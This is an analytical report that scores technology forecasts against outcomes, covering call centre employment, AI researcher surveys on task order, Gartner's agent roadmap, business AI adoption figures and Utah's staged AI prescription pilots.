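The best evidence on call centre jobs worldwide comes from *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. Employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Over the 70 quarters since 2009 that the firm examined, employment fell year on year only in the latest eight, and the latest fall was the steepest.

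Revelio Labs found that the decline began in high-income countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call centre jobs grew in step with other office jobs until ChatGPT came out, then stalled or declined while the others kept growing, so a general slump in office work is an unlikely cause. Other changes that affected only call centres could have contributed, but AI is probably responsible for part of the fall.

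The 5.3 percent fall is still small compared with the forecasts. On a rough base of Gartner's 17 million agents, it is about 900,000 jobs. Even at $47,000 each, that comes to $42 billion a year, about half of the saving Gartner predicted for 2026. Companies may also have saved money by not hiring people they would otherwise have needed, which headcounts can't measure.

Outsourcing employment has kept growing in the Philippines, one of the industry's largest centres. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million. Sellers (2026), in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, contrasts this growth with a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that customer support would be "totally gone".

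The Philippine and global figures are compatible. Companies in rich countries can cut staff at home and send some of the remaining work abroad, and AI may make that easier. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that work moves between countries more easily once language is less of a barrier. The Philippine total also includes back-office work done outside call centres.

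But growth there is slowing. Ammachchi (2026), in *The Philippine Paradox*, notes that the industry's export revenue is rising faster than its workforce. The wider outsourcing industry once aimed to employ 2.5 million people by 2028, but its best case is now 2.14 million. In the Straits Times column, the economist J.C. Punongbayan sees this partly as a correction of an over-ambitious target, but adds that hiring might have been stronger without automation.

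Jamaica shows how hard it is to attribute job losses to AI. Its outsourcing sector lost a third of its jobs in two years, leaving about 40,000. In the Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026), the head of the industry association blamed low productivity, a hurricane in October 2025 and a shortage of workers. Industry leaders have a reason to play down AI, since they need to attract clients and recruits, but the hurricane could explain part of the loss.

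### Assistance, resolution and replacement

L.E.K. Consulting was right that AI would help staff before it replaced many of them. Gartner said in 2023 that AI was assisting a human agent in most of the interactions that involved it. In August 2025 Gartner predicted that 73 percent of service organisations would have AI tools that assist agents by the end of that year. Even if the actual figure was much lower, it was probably well above the 20 percent that had cut staff because of AI. However, assistance was not the first step for every company, because many were already using scripted chatbots to serve customers by 2019.

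In a study published in 2025 and cited by The Straits Times, customer support workers with an AI assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour, and less experienced workers gained the most. At that rate, a company with a fixed number of issues would need about 13 percent fewer working hours (1 − 1/1.15). AI assistance can therefore reduce staff numbers even if a person still handles every case.

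This is one reason companies could cut jobs before chatbots resolved most cases. Another is that companies cut staff because they expected savings, or for reasons unrelated to AI. Kathy Ross of Gartner said in February 2026 that the general economy had influenced most recent reductions more than automation alone.

How well the predicted order held depends on what counts as replacement. A simple roadmap has three stages, in which AI first assists staff, then resolves most cases, and finally replaces staff. If staff cuts at a fifth of organisations count as replacement, the third stage came before the second, which the industry as a whole does not appear to have reached. Two of the three pairs of stages are then in the right order and one is not, for an order score of (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. A random ordering would score at least that well half the time. If replacement means that most service jobs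 have gone, it hasn't happened either. The order of the last two stages is then undecided, and the score is 1, although only the first stage has been reached.

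## Expert surveys on which AI abilities would come first

Most of the forecasts for RPA and chatbots came from firms that sell software or advice to the companies adopting it. AI researchers have also made forecasts, which cover a much wider range of abilities. In 2016 a team led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked researchers when machines would be able to do 32 tasks, from folding laundry to proving new theorems. Most of the tasks belong to separate lines of research, so predicting their order is a test of foresight, and ten years later there are enough results to score the predictions. The answers forecast when machines would be able to do each task, not when they would be deployed to do it.

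### How the surveys worked

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21 percent) replied. Respondents were similar to a sample of non-respondents in seniority, citations and country of origin, but people with strong views may still have been more likely to reply.

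A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system to do it within a year, whether or not any chose to. Each task went to a random group of 24 to 52 respondents. Some gave the number of years until the task had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within fixed periods, such as 10 or 50 years. Both groups were asked for the same information, but the answers for fixed periods tended to imply later dates.

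Grace and colleagues calculated the published medians by fitting a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers, showing how the chance rises over time, and then averaging the curves. The median is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50 percent, not the middle answer. If one respondent gives a task a 90 percent chance within ten years and another gives it 10 percent, the average is 50 percent and the median is ten years, although neither respondent thinks the chances are even at that point. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reports that taking the median of the curves instead of the average changes the overall forecast a great deal, but expresses very low confidence that this would be an improvement.

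Nobody ranked the tasks. Their order comes from comparing the medians of different small groups, so small gaps between medians mean little.

AI Impacts repeated the survey twice, with nearly identical questions. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) had 738 replies, a 17 percent response rate, from authors at the same two conferences. The October 2023 edition added four more venues and seven more tasks, and offered respondents $50. It received 2,778 replies, a 15 percent response rate, and about 250 estimates per task (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). A separate 2019 survey, published as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), reworded so many questions that AI Impacts considers much of its data not directly comparable.

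### Ten tasks and their dates

The table compares median forecasts with outcomes for ten of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey, covering games, language, robots and mathematics.

| Task | Median forecast | Arrived | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 years (2020) | 2019 | Pluribus |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 5.6 years (2022) | Not yet | |
| Transcribe noisy, accented speech as well as a person | 7.8 years (2024) | 2022 | Whisper |
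| Write simple, readable Python programs | 8.2 years (2024) | 2021 | Codex |
| Build any LEGO set from its instructions | 8.4 years (2024) | Not yet | |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 8.8 years (2025) | 2020, disputed | Agent57 |
| Write a school history essay that gets high marks | 9.6 years (2026) | 2023, disputed | GPT-4 |
| Beat the best Go players after no more practice games than they have played | 17.6 years (2034) | Not yet, disputed | |
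| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 33.8 years (2050) | 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2 |
| Routinely prove new theorems that top journals would publish | 43.4 years (2059) | 2026, disputed | OpenAI's models |

The dates start from a blog post by Patrick Levermore of the think tank Rethink Priorities. Levermore (2023) reviewed all 32 tasks in February 2023 and judged that AI had achieved ten, including poker, speech and Python. For these three, the table gives the year of the system that probably achieved each task.

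Levermore judged that the Atari task had not been achieved, although in 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 had beaten the standard human scores on the usual test set of 57 Atari games, which is only some of the games made for the console. Levermore also judged the essay task unmet, three months after ChatGPT came out. A month later, OpenAI released GPT-4, which got the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, an exam that includes essays.

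The survey's Go task was to build a program that learns Go from as few games as a person does. DeepMind's AlphaGo didn't meet that condition when it beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, two months before the survey began. It had probably played a hundred million games against itself, compared with Lee's 50,000. No laboratory seems to have shown a program that meets the condition, but it isn't clear that any has tried hard.

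The evidence on robots is thinner. Neither the laundry task nor the LEGO task had been achieved by February 2023. Robots have since folded clothes in many demonstrations, but none appears to have matched a shop employee's speed or to be able to build whatever LEGO set it is given. Automation of other physical work has advanced, as Waymo's driverless taxis show. Grace and colleagues' respondents expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers by 2027, which may turn out to be one of their better forecasts.

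### Mathematics in 2025 and 2026

The most surprising dates in the table are for mathematics. High school mathematics was a challenge for AI as late as mid-2024, according to *FrontierMath*, a page by the research group Epoch AI on its benchmark of unsolved problems. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind model scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records this as gold-medal standard.

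The Putnam competition, for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, is harder. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, far more than the best human entrant. The problems had been public for almost a year, so the result is slightly weaker evidence than a live entry would have been. But Epoch AI says that by the end of 2025 AI systems were solving problems meant only for top human experts, so 2025 is a safe date for this milestone.

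Research mathematics followed within months. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, about how often the same distance can occur among a given number of points in a plane. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge reported that this was the first prominent open problem central to its subfield that AI had solved on its own. In August OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved ten more problems. Each had been open for at least ten years, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000*. One result improved a general bound from 1978 on how densely spheres can be packed in high dimensions. The proofs were written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

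By July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, AI systems had made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own. Whether they met the survey's description can still be disputed, because it asked for a system that "routinely" proves publishable theorems and also thinks of the theorems to prove. In August the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI's model had solved at most 1 to 5 percent of the conjectures it tried. By then AI systems had solved three of the 50 problems in Epoch AI's benchmark, mostly among the less interesting ones. These low figures don't rule out routine proofs of publishable theorems, because human specialists had failed to solve these problems and most published theorems are much easier. It is harder to tell whether AI also chooses good theorems, since the best-known results all answered questions that people had asked.

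### The score, pair by pair

Ten tasks make 45 pairs. The next table compares each task with every task that respondents expected to come later. Speech, Python and LEGO are tied because their median forecasts all fell in 2024, and the pairs among laundry, LEGO and Go are undecided.

| Task | Right | Wrong | Tied or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Laundry | 0 | 6 (speech, Python, Atari, essay, Putnam, theorems) | 2 |
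| Speech | 4 | 1 (Atari) | 2 |
| Python | 4 | 1 (Atari) | 1 |
| LEGO | 0 | 4 (Atari, essay, Putnam, theorems) | 1 |
| Atari | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Essay | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Go | 0 | 2 (Putnam, theorems) | 0 |
| Putnam | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 14 | 6 |

The order score is (25 − 14)/39, or 0.28, with seven of the ten tasks arrived. A random ordering would do as well about one time in six. The score depends very little on the disputed arrivals, but a great deal on the robots:

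| Version | Right | Wrong | Order score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten tasks | 25 | 14 | 0.28 |
| Without the four disputed tasks | 7 | 4 | 0.27 |
| Theorems counted as not yet arrived | 25 | 11 | 0.39 |
| Without laundry and LEGO | 23 | 4 | 0.70 |
| Medians of respondents who were asked for years | 20 | 16 | 0.11 |

The last row uses the medians Levermore lists, which come only from respondents who gave years instead of probabilities. These were 7 years for the essay, 8.5 for the Go program, and 10 for both speech and Python. Asking the question differently changed the predicted order and removed most of the remaining forecasting skill.

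If someone had scored the same ten tasks in February 2023, before the essay and the mathematics, the result would have been (21 − 6)/27, or 0.56. Levermore also judged the forecasts favourably at that time, using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Perfect forecasts score 0, and always saying 50 percent scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. When Levermore randomly shuffled their dates among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, which suggested that they knew something about which areas would move fastest.

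That evidence is weaker than it looks, because Levermore shuffled the dates only once, and another shuffle could have scored better or worse. Ten of the 32 tasks had arrived, so a forecaster who gave every task the same 31 percent chance would have matched the researchers' score of 0.21. But that forecaster would have needed to know the overall rate in advance, and Levermore somewhat penalised the researchers by rounding probabilities down. Levermore estimated that the researchers had expected about nine tasks to arrive by 2023, so they got the overall pace about right.

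### Why the order broke

Laundry and LEGO account for ten of the 14 wrong pairs. The roboticist Hans Moravec described the underlying problem in 1988, when he wrote that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He argued that perception and movement had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing the work their brains are doing. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it hard because they are not well adapted to it. How hard a task feels to a person is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine.

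To fold a T-shirt, a robot has to find the collar in a heap, pick up a single layer of cloth, and adjust as the shirt changes shape each time it is touched. A Putnam problem fits in a paragraph that gives all the information needed to solve it.

A machine can also practise mathematics much faster than it can practise folding clothes. A model can try thousands of proofs overnight, and a program such as Lean can check them without human help. A failed proof leaves almost nothing to reset, but when a robot drops a shirt, somebody or something has to put it back. The internet also holds an enormous amount of written mathematics, code and essays, but no comparable record of what hands feel when they fold cloth. A similar difference had put speech ahead of vision in DARPA's programme.

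Moravec's observation was well known to AI researchers in 2016, yet they still expected robots to fold laundry within six years. Early demonstrations may have misled them. A robot at Berkeley had folded towels in 2010, but it took more than 20 minutes for each. Matching the speed of a shop employee may have looked like ordinary engineering from there. Research mathematics had no demonstration to build on, and large language models did not yet exist.

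Games departed from the predicted order for a different reason. New levels of the computer game Angry Birds had the earliest median forecast of all 32 tasks, three years, yet in February 2023 Levermore judged that no program had beaten the best human players. Laboratories had moved money and people from games to language models, which could earn revenue, so the delay probably does not mean that the game is harder than writing Python. Respondents were told to ignore what laboratories would choose to work on, but outsiders can see only what laboratories have done, so they cannot tell whether a task is too hard or has been neglected. That is why Angry Birds is not among the ten tasks scored here and why the Go result is disputed.

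Levermore found that by 2023 text and coding had advanced faster than the researchers expected, and robotics and games more slowly. This description is accurate, but Moravec's paradox explains only part of the pattern, and the rest comes from which abilities companies funded.

### Whether later surveys did better

Respondents in 2023 expected AI to do the mathematics tasks much sooner than respondents in 2016 had. They gave it at least an even chance of succeeding at the Putnam competition within ten years, compared with 34 years in the 2016 survey. They expected AI to prove publishable theorems in 2045 and to solve a long-unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 2050.

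Respondents still expected laundry and LEGO within ten years and research mathematics last. One of the new tasks was installing the electrical wiring in a new house, which they expected in 17 years, before either kind of research mathematics. Three years later, AI has done both kinds, including OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes Millennium problem in September 2026, but no robot is known to have wired a house unaided. Of the three pairs these tasks form, only publishable theorems before famous problems can count as right, and that order was almost certain to hold because a solution to a famous problem is also a publishable theorem. With one pair right and two wrong, the order score is (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33.

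Most of the other changes were also to the dates. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the median moved earlier for 21 of the 32 shared tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year. Among respondents who were asked for years, the forecast for publishable theorems moved by less than a tenth of a year and the forecast for laundry by less than a year. The margins of error were several years wide, so small changes in either could have gone unnoticed. In the 2025 version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016 and found that 15 had moved later and three earlier. Later dates are sensible for tasks that AI had not managed by the forecast date, such as laundry.

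Respondents revised their forecasts to match what they could already see. They pushed back the dates for tasks that were already late and brought contest mathematics forward once language models had begun to improve, but they didn't conclude that AI might master research mathematics before housework.

A 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review of forecasting methods, reports that a quarter of them put the chance at 81 percent and another quarter at 30 percent. AI solved one 14 years before that deadline. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts did better than professional forecasters and the public but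 still underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd's comparison covers only speed, but the experts surveyed by Grace and colleagues also got the order of abilities wrong.

### The defence from wide ranges

Grace and colleagues wrote that AI researchers are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and they published the spread of opinion along with the medians. In the 2023 survey, the same overall question produced very different dates depending on its wording. Respondents asked about tasks gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every one by 2047, while those asked about occupations put the date at 2116. That gap is a reason to doubt the precision of the surveys' other dates.

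The ranges also hold up fairly well one task at a time, although the respondents don't claim to be forecasters. For each task, Levermore lists the median dates they gave for a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance. If these are well judged, about two of the ten tasks should fall outside the 10 to 90 percent range, and three did. AI managed Atari and the Putnam competition before their 10 percent dates, and it has now missed the 90 percent date for laundry. Publishable theorems arrived almost exactly at their 10 percent date, ten years after the survey. Go and LEGO remain unsolved, but their 90 percent dates are still ahead.

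The defence is much weaker for the order in which the tasks arrived. The median respondents gave laundry a 90 percent chance by 2026 and the Putnam competition a 10 percent chance by 2031. If the two were independent, the chance that AI would manage the Putnam by 2025 but still not laundry by the end of 2026 would have been under 1 percent. They are probably not independent, since faster AI progress in general would bring both forward, and that makes the outcome even more surprising. The 32 tasks make 496 pairs, so some surprises of this size are bound to occur by luck, and it is easy to pick the worst pair afterwards. But LEGO and laundry both fell behind all of the language and mathematics tasks due after 2024.

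The range for folding laundry ran from 2018 to 2026, and the range for proving publishable theorems ran from 2026 to 2106. Because the two ranges met only at 2026, a reader in 2016 who took the full uncertainty into account would still have been almost sure that machines would fold laundry before they proved publishable theorems.

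## Gartner's five stages for AI agents in business software

On 26 August 2025 Gartner published a roadmap for AI agents in *enterprise applications*, the programs that organisations use for work such as accounting, sales and personnel records. It has one stage for each year from 2025 to 2029. The roadmap predicts what companies will find in the software they buy, whereas the surveys of AI researchers asked what a laboratory could build. Gartner's hype cycle of the same year placed agents at the peak, with a trough to come, but the roadmap includes no decline.

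A travel expenses program can illustrate the stages. In 2025 it has an assistant that explains the rules when an employee asks. In 2026 it has an agent that reads the receipts, fills in the claim and submits it. In 2027 several agents share the job, with one reading receipts, another checking them against the rules and a third querying doubtful ones. By 2028 the employee asks for a trip to Madrid, and agents in the calendar, the booking system and the expenses program arrange it together. By 2029 the employee can create an agent, perhaps to chase colleagues for missing receipts.

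### The revision after ten days

On 5 September Gartner revised the release. The numbers stayed the same, but the wording around them changed.

| Stage | Date | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants | End of 2025 | In "almost every" enterprise application | In "most" |
| Task-specific agents | 2026 | In 40%, up from less than 5% | In "up to 40%" |
| Cooperating agents within an application | 2027 | One-third of agent implementations combine agents with different skills | Same |
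| Agents across applications | 2028 | A third of user experiences move from the applications' own screens to agents | Same |
| Workers' skills | 2029 | At least half of knowledge workers learn to work with, govern "and" create agents | "or" create agents |

The first version quoted the analyst Anushree Verma, who expected task-specific agents "by 2026" and "multiagent ecosystems by 2029". The revised quotation describes much the same progression without dates. The change may have been a correction, since the body of the release put the ecosystems in 2028. Gartner also relabelled its forecast for 2035, in which agents bring in more than $450 billion, as a "best case scenario", and dropped a remark by Verma about agents handling tasks "without human involvement".

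The change to "up to 40%" matters most. If 12 percent of applications had agents at the end of 2026, the first forecast would be wrong, but the revised one, read literally, would be right. The headline and opening sentence still say 40 percent without "up to", so the revised release contains both forecasts. The change made the forecast harder to disprove, so a fair test uses the first version. It was not hindsight, though, because nobody could have learned much about agents in ten days.

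In June 2025 Gartner had forecast that 33 percent of enterprise applications would include agentic AI by 2028, up from less than 1 percent in 2024. Growth at a constant annual rate between those figures would put the share at about 6 percent in 2026, far below the 40 percent in the August roadmap. Verma spoke for the firm both times. Neither release describes a method, so outsiders can't tell whether Gartner had found new evidence in those two months or had started using a looser definition of an agent.

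### Which stages anyone could check

Cooperating agents depend on task-specific agents, because a program can't combine several agents before it has one. A vendor can add an agent without an assistant, although Gartner calls assistants the precursor of agents. Gartner's example of a task-specific agent watches a company's network for attacks without anyone having to chat with it.

Agents that work across applications don't depend on the earlier stages. Computer use lets a language model work through the screen as an RPA bot does, so one outside agent can go from the calendar to the booking site to the expenses program even if none of them has a built-in agent. Software vendors decide when to build agents into their applications, but AI laboratories can release agents that work across applications at any time. The order in which the two kinds of agent arrive is therefore the only real test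 of the roadmap, and Gartner predicted that built-in agents would arrive two years earlier.

The stages also count different things. Anyone with a catalogue of business software could check how many programs have assistants or agents. Researchers could survey agent projects to find what share combine several agents, but a third would meet that forecast whether there were 30 projects or 30,000. The 2028 figure is untestable because no one can count "user experiences". Gartner's June forecast that agents would make 15 percent of day-to-day work decisions by 2028 is also untestable, because no one can count those decisions.

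Whether the forecast about workers' skills comes true can depend on whether it says "and" or "or". Suppose that by the end of 2027 assistants and task-specific agents have arrived, the two kinds of cooperating agents have not, and half of knowledge workers have learned to work with an agent but not to create one. The first version says "and", which requires both skills, so the skills stage has not arrived. Seven pairs of stages are then in the right order and none in the wrong order, for an order score of 1. The revised version says "or", which requires only one of the skills, so the stage has arrived ahead of two that should have preceded it. Seven pairs are still right but two are wrong, and the score falls to (7 − 2)/9, or 0.56.

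### The two stages due by now

Nobody appears to have published a count of applications that include AI assistants or agents, so the first two stages cannot be judged firmly.

The result for assistants depends on whether one counts programs or the time staff spend in them. Suppose a company runs 100 programs, and its staff spend 80 percent of their time in five big ones from Microsoft, SAP and Salesforce. If only those five have assistants, the share is 5 percent by program and 80 percent by time. All three vendors had built assistants into their main products before the end of 2025, so "most" may well be right by time. "Almost every" was probably wrong by either measure, because companies keep many small, old programs that nobody updates.

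To reach 40 percent of applications by the end of December 2026, as Gartner forecast, task-specific agents had to spread at least eightfold in 16 months. Vendors can ship agents much faster than customers can adopt them, because one software update puts an agent in front of every customer, whether or not anyone switches it on. Vendors can also relabel what they already sell. Gartner calls this "agent washing", and estimated in June 2025 that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors claiming to sell agents really did. The forecast is plausible going by vendors' labels, but much less so if an agent has to meet Gartner's own definition and complete complex tasks from end to end.

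### What businesses use

Official statistics on AI use give a rough upper limit on the use of agents, since any business that uses an agent is using AI. The main American survey, run by the U.S. Census Bureau, questions 200,000 businesses every two weeks from a panel of 1.2 million, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 percent of businesses used AI from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the same survey by the consultancy Kent Applied, puts the share at 24.6 percent by early October.

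That ceiling could be slightly too low, because some owners may not notice AI inside software they already had. The jump from nearly 10 percent in August 2025 is also partly due to a change in the questionnaire. In November 2025, the bureau changed its question from AI use in "producing goods or services" to AI use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

Most American businesses are tiny, and enterprise applications are mainly for larger ones. Willison calculated an average of 40.7 percent for firms with 250 or more employees over the six surveys to October 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32 percent when weighted by employment.

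Other surveys report far more use because they ask different people. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives figures ranging from 55.9 percent of American businesses in payment records from the company Ramp to nearly nine in ten organisations in a McKinsey survey. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

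None of these figures is about agents. The closest figures for agents are that 17 percent of organisations had deployed them and more than 60 percent expected to within two years. Enterprise DNA, a training company, attributes these figures to Gartner's first hype cycle devoted to agents, published in 2026.

That expectation is somewhat doubtful, because American towns planned far more online bill payment than they introduced. Companies have predicted their own adoption more accurately over short periods. TechInformed reports a US government study of the Census data, in which over 20 percent of firms in late 2025 expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were. Their forecasts had been less accurate in 2023, when firms expected AI use to grow by more than a quarter over six months and it grew by 14 percent.

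### Pilots and full autonomy

In May and June 2025 Gartner surveyed 360 people who manage business applications at organisations with at least 250 employees. Three-quarters said they were piloting, deploying or had already deployed some form of AI agent. Only 15 percent were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents, which Gartner defined as agents that pursue goals without human oversight.

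The first figure includes everything from a two-person trial to company-wide use, and the second includes people who were only considering letting agents run without oversight. At least 60 percent of respondents were therefore working with agents but not considering that step. Lack of trust was the main reason. Only 19 percent had high or complete trust in their vendor's protection against invented answers, 74 percent saw agents as a new way in for attackers, and 13 percent strongly agreed that they had the right rules and controls for agents.

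The roadmap counts the agents that come with applications, and these have disappointed many buyers. Gartner reported in an October 2025 release that 81 percent of people who manage marketing software were piloting or had implemented agents. Of those, 45 percent said that vendors' agents fell short of the promised business performance.

Scaling is further behind. Gartner surveyed 1,303 people at organisations with at least $50 million in revenue between January and April 2026, and only 22 percent of the organisations had scaled any kind of AI across several business units or put AI first in how they work. The news story *Gartner sees untamed growth in agentic AI* (2026) reports an average of about 15 agents per Fortune 500 company in 2025. Each of those companies would count as an adopter, but the average one would fall short of the 50 automations that Deloitte used as its threshold for scale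 in RPA. The story also reports a Gartner forecast of 150,000 agents per company by 2028, which would require more than twentyfold growth every year for three years.

### The cancellation forecast

In the June 2025 release, Gartner also predicted that companies would cancel over 40 percent of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. According to DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026), Gartner's Japanese branch was still repeating the forecast in August 2026.

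The only survey in the June release was a poll of 3,412 people who attended a Gartner webinar that January. Nineteen percent said their organisation had invested significantly in agents, and 42 percent said it had invested conservatively. The poll can't support a figure of 40 percent for cancellations, because it was about spending and people who attend technology webinars are not a representative sample of businesses.

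It is also unclear whether the forecast covers only projects already running in June 2025 or every project started before 2028. Suppose 100 projects were running in mid-2025 and companies cancel 45 of them. They also start 300 more in 2027 and cancel 30 of those that year. The cancellation rate is 45 percent on the first reading and about 19 percent (75 of 400) on the second. Checking either rate would require following individual projects, as Gill did for expert systems.

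A 40 percent cancellation rate wouldn't be especially bad. Most of the expert systems Gill traced were out of use within five years. Many agent projects are cheap experiments, and a company that stops one after three months may have learned what it wanted to know. Still, the stated reason, unclear value, is believable. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

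The cancellations need not conflict with the roadmap. If a company tries the agent in its expenses program and then switches it off, the project has ended, but the program still includes an agent and counts towards the 40 percent. Both of Gartner's forecasts could come true even if few people use the agents they have paid for.

### Cooperating agents before 2027

Companies could already use cooperating agents when Gartner predicted them for 2027. In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic described the research feature of its Claude assistant, which was available to business customers. One copy of the model plans the search and starts several others, which look for information at the same time and report back. Anthropic said that such a system processes about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat, which limits it to tasks worth the expense.

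This shows that the capability exists and has been deployed to some extent, but not whether one-third of all agent implementations will use agents with different skills, as Gartner forecast. Copies of one model that search for different things only loosely fit that description. Enterprise DNA reports that Gartner's 2026 hype cycle for agents includes tools for coordinating several agents, so vendors are selling them, but no published survey seems to measure how many customers use them.

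The forecast may still be easy to meet. If 17 percent of organisations have deployed agents and each counts as one implementation, a third of those implementations would come from about 6 percent of organisations. Early adopters are also the most likely to try several agents at once, so the share could reach a third while agents are still rare, then fall below that as more cautious companies join.

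### Utah's sequence, fixed by rule

None of Gartner's five stages covers how far people will let an agent act alone, although trust was the main obstacle in Gartner's own survey. Utah has published a sequence of stages for this. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported in October that the state had approved an AI system from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne, with doctors' checks in three stages. The service is for adults whose acne is not severe, and the software can choose only from approved topical treatments.

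Two published accounts of the checks differ in detail. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes Nolla's programme, while *Frequently Asked Questions* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy) describes the general scheme for such pilots.

| Stage | Patients | Checks in Nolla's programme | Checks in the state's general scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
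| 1 | 100 | A doctor approves each prescription before the patient gets it | Two doctors approve each one |
| 2 | 500 | A doctor reviews prescriptions afterwards, every day | Every week |
| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews a sample every week | At least 10% every month |

Under the state's scheme, a pilot advances only if it reaches the required number of patients, doctors agree with at least 95 percent of the software's decisions, and the software has not missed a single *hard stop*, a case it must refuse, such as a pregnant patient. The office writes that pilots advance "on evidence, not on schedule", and that a missed benchmark "stops the advance". A severe injury to a patient sends the pilot back to full review by doctors. None of the stage models of computing or online government included a return to an earlier stage.

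The dates are as uncertain as those in any forecast. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its system's recommendations in earlier cases. If the true rate is exactly 96 percent and the office judges the system on 100 independent cases, the chance of at least 95 agreements is about 79 percent. A system whose true rate is above the 95 percent needed to pass would therefore still fail about one time in five.

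Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, which uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs, moved slowly. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that after seven months a doctor still had to approve every renewal. In the first five months, doctors agreed with 91 percent of the renewals that the system recommended, or 97 percent if only one of two doctors had to agree. The pilot agreement has its own criteria, but the system would meet a 95 percent threshold only by the second measure.

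The state also raised the threshold for lighter checks during the pilot. Doctronic could originally apply after 250 prescriptions in total, but it now needs 250 in each group of medicines, so with ten groups the minimum would be 2,500. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) is a reply to a letter from 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board, who had called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board had learned of the pilot only after it went live. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, though outside testers had found weaknesses that someone might exploit to abuse the system.

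Scoring whether Utah's stages happened in the predicted order would be meaningless, because the state enforces the order. The sequence does list conditions for the next step, which a clinic or a rival company can check against the monthly reports that each company has to file. Gartner's roadmap gives a date for the next step but no conditions.

Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs federal approval. The pilot is due to end on 5 October 2027, whichever stage it has reached, unless Utah extends it.

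## AI developers' and forecasters' timetables for autonomous AI

Gartner's roadmap covers agents built into software that companies buy. AI developers and outside forecasters have published sequences that go much further, to AI that makes discoveries and does its own research. OpenAI published a five-level scale in 2024 and two dated goals in 2025. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario with a date for almost every step.

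### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI showed its staff the scale on 9 July 2024, and Bloomberg reported it two days later. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the definitions in the company's document, and PYMNTS repeats the more demanding definitions from Bloomberg's article. Neither set of definitions includes dates.

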